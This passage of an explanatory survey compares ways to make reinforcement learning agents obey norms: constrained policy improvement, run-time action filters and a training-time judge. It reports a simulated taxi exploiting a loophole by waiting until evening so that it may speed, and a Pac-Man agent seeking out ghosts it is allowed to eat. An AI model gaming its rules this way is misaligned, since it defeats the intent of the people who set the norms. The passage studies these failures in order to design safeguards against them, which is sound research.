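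They also tried a rule that lets the drone cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. A policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40 points, because it depended only on the drone's current square and couldn't switch to the short route after the inspection. Many duties depend on the past in this way, including any duty to keep a promise. A designer can make each state record whether the cargo has been inspected, but this doubles the number of states.

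### Improving a policy only within its duty

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start with a policy that fulfils the duty and look for policies with a higher reward that also fulfil it. The reward describes only the robot's mission. For example, a care robot might get a higher reward for quickly reminding someone to take her medication, helping her shower and making her breakfast. Separate norms would require breakfast to come after the shower on most days and allow her to linger over her coffee.

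Their algorithm handles duties of the form P≥λ(Φ until Ψ). This means that the robot has at least a probability λ of reaching a state where Ψ is true, with Φ true at every step before that. For example, Φ could be "not in a hazard" and Ψ "at the goal". The algorithm first looks for a policy that meets this requirement. It then goes through the states one by one and tries to improve the policy's action in each:

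1. Calculate the expected reward under the current policy, and the chance of satisfying the formula from each state.
2. For each action available in the state, calculate the chance of satisfying the formula if the robot takes that action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard every action for which this chance is below λ.
4. Find the remaining action with the highest expected reward, and adopt it if it is better than the current one.

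Each change increases the expected reward and there are only finitely many policies, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

The third step does not ensure that every policy along the way fulfils the duty, although Makarova and Abbas argue that every one does. Suppose λ is 0.4, and a robot has a 50% chance of reaching a lift and otherwise gets stuck. From the lift, it takes a route that always reaches the patient, so its overall chance of reaching the patient is 0.5. Another route from the lift has a higher reward but reaches the patient only half the time. The algorithm accepts this route because 0.5 is above 0.4, but the overall chance falls to 0.25. The algorithm could fix this by recalculating the chance from the starting state after each change and undoing the change if the result is below λ. The argument that it eventually stops would still hold.

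The final policy is a local optimum. No single permissible change can improve it, but a better policy may require two changes at once. For instance, a care robot might do best by taking a ramp slowly. Taking the ramp at normal speed would be too dangerous, and slowing down on its old route would only waste time, so the algorithm would never make either change.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small MDPs. In the first, with four states, it reached the best possible value, 71.05, in four steps. In the second, with six states, it improved the value from 14.64 to 26.03 and stopped, although the best permissible policy was worth 78.71. The policy it stopped at differs from the best permissible one in two states. Changing only the first would almost restore the starting policy. The algorithm tried changing the second but did not keep the change.

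Makarova and Abbas can make the algorithm sometimes adopt a random permissible action even if it earns less. In a task that required at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. They knew which policy was best because they had listed every possible one, which is practical only for very small MDPs. Even the drone, with four actions in each of 16 squares, has over four billion policies that choose one action per square.

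### Filtering actions while the robot runs

Another approach leaves the learned policy as it is and puts a rule engine between the robot and its actions. The simulated arm that rejected illegal pushes worked this way, using defeasible deontic logic. Emery Neufeld and colleagues had experimented with such a supervisor for a learning agent in 2021, using a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earns extra points but the norms forbid it.

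In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes a design in which a supervisor receives the agent's observations, determines which actions are legal and passes only these to the agent, which picks the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz points out two weaknesses. First, a legal action can lead to a position where a violation is unavoidable. Second, if no action is legal, the agent has to pick an illegal one, but it has learned only about rewards and cannot predict which violation would have the worst consequences.

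A robot also does not learn its duty from a filter. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained an agent on 24 random grids of 12 by 12 squares. Coins earned points, but the agent had a duty to keep at least a 75% chance of never touching one, and a filter blocked any action that would violate this duty. When the agent learned from the reward alone, its policy had on average less than a 20% chance of avoiding the coins once the filter was off, so a designer would have to keep the filter on permanently. When training also adjusted the policy towards the duty, the chance rose but levelled off on average below the required 75%.

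A filter can also correct actions instead of blocking them. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that looks for an action that is close to the robot's own choice and has a low penalty for violating norms. The filter always produces an action, but that action may still break a norm if the penalties have too little weight.

### A judge during training

Alcaraz uses the rule engine during training instead. After each action, a program called the judge determines whether the result violates a norm. Stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments, and the judge works out which arguments defeat which. For example, one norm prohibits stopping on the road. The argument "this is a taxi" defeats that norm, since taxis have to pick people up, but "there is a parking space nearby" defeats the exception, so the norm applies again. Evaluating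 a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them took only about 6 milliseconds.

Like an earlier agent of Neufeld's, the taxi learns two numbers for each action in each state, the expected reward and the expected number of violations. It first narrows its options to those with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose a customer is waiting at the roadside in a 50 km/h zone, with a parking space nearby:

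| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. Alcaraz scores violations separately from the reward because a large enough reward could outweigh them if they were only deducted from it.

He tested the design on a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. The taxi then earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a second version, which had no penalty for waiting without a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, also without a violation.

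But in the second version, the taxi was allowed to speed if it had a passenger in the evening, because by then the passenger would be late. The taxi exploited this loophole by waiting until evening to pick the passenger up. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and finds the same incentive in a version of Pac-Man where the agent may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ones.

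Alcaraz proposes that the robot also count the norms it fails to follow when it brought about the exception itself. It would be responsible for an exception if another action would have made it less likely. The robot would first avoid violations, then minimise this count, and only then consider its reward. The taxi would then gain nothing by waiting, because speeding in the evening would add to the count.

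A more flexible version of the taxi tolerates a small number of extra violations. With a margin of one, it took a short cut over the pavement and earned more. The margin applies separately to each decision, so the taxi could exceed it many times on a single trip.

### When every action breaks a norm

The three designs differ most when the robot has no compliant option.

| | Constrained policy improvement | Filter at run time | Judge during training |
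|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | probability of compliance in the model, with the extra check from the starting state | every action is legal, if a legal one exists | none proved |
| What it needs in advance | all states and transition probabilities | rules, and a way to tell which apply | rules, and many training runs |
| Work while the robot runs | look up an action | apply the rules at every step | look up the expected violations and rewards |
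| If full compliance is impossible | finds no policy to start from | the robot picks an illegal action without having learned about violations | the robot picks the action with the fewest expected violations |

If a robot cannot fulfil its duty, constrained policy improvement shows this before the robot starts work. The designer can then change the task or use the policy most likely to comply. But Alcaraz objects that a realistic environment may have too many states to store. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work.

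The taxi's method handles conflicts better because it learns which actions lead to fewer violations later, but its basic form treats every violation as equally bad. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights or the order. For a robot that could injure someone, it would be sensible both to verify the policy in advance and to keep a filter running in case the model is wrong.

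None of this evidence comes from a physical robot. The drone, the taxi and Pac-Man moved on grids in software, and the cart was a model with 50,000 states.

### Does a bad reward create a bad duty?

In expected act utilitarianism, whatever the best-paid policies guarantee becomes a duty. The drone's best-paid policy almost always crosses the playground. In the logic, the drone therefore has no duty to avoid the playground, and this formula is true:

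⊙ₑ[drone s-stit: P≥0.75(eventually playground)].

Under the logic, the drone ought to follow a strategy that will probably take it over the children. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the drone has an obligation to avoid the playground, but the designers impose that requirement from outside, and the policy that meets it violates the drone's duties as the logic defines them. The formula is still useful as a warning about what the reward encourages, but an overseer should not read it as moral approval.

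Makarova and Abbas partly answer this objection by separating the mission from the duty. Their method uses the mission's reward only to choose among policies that already fulfil the duty, so a carelessly chosen reward can't make it obligatory, or even permissible, to cross the playground.

To stay within stit logic, however, they assume that the duty comes from maximising a second, hidden reward, which nobody writes down and their algorithm never uses. They also acknowledge a circularity. The duty is supposed to follow from the values assigned to histories, but a designer may need a logical criterion to decide which histories deserve the highest value.

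In some cases, no reward of the usual kind makes exactly the permissible policies optimal. Suppose a robot chooses once between a safe square and a dangerous one, and picks the safe one with probability q. If the safe square is worth a and the dangerous one b, its expected reward is qa + (1 − q)b. A duty to be safe with a probability of at least 0.75 permits every q from 0.75 to 1. For all of these to be optimal, a and b would have to be equal, but then always choosing the dangerous square, which the duty forbids, would also be optimal.

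The separation therefore works by letting people state the duty directly, and in practice it gives up the idea that duties come from rewards. This seems worthwhile, because an overseer can read a formula and object to it. A robot that maximises its reward will still exploit mistakes in the formula, as the taxi did when it waited for evening, but the designer can at least find the exception responsible and rewrite it.
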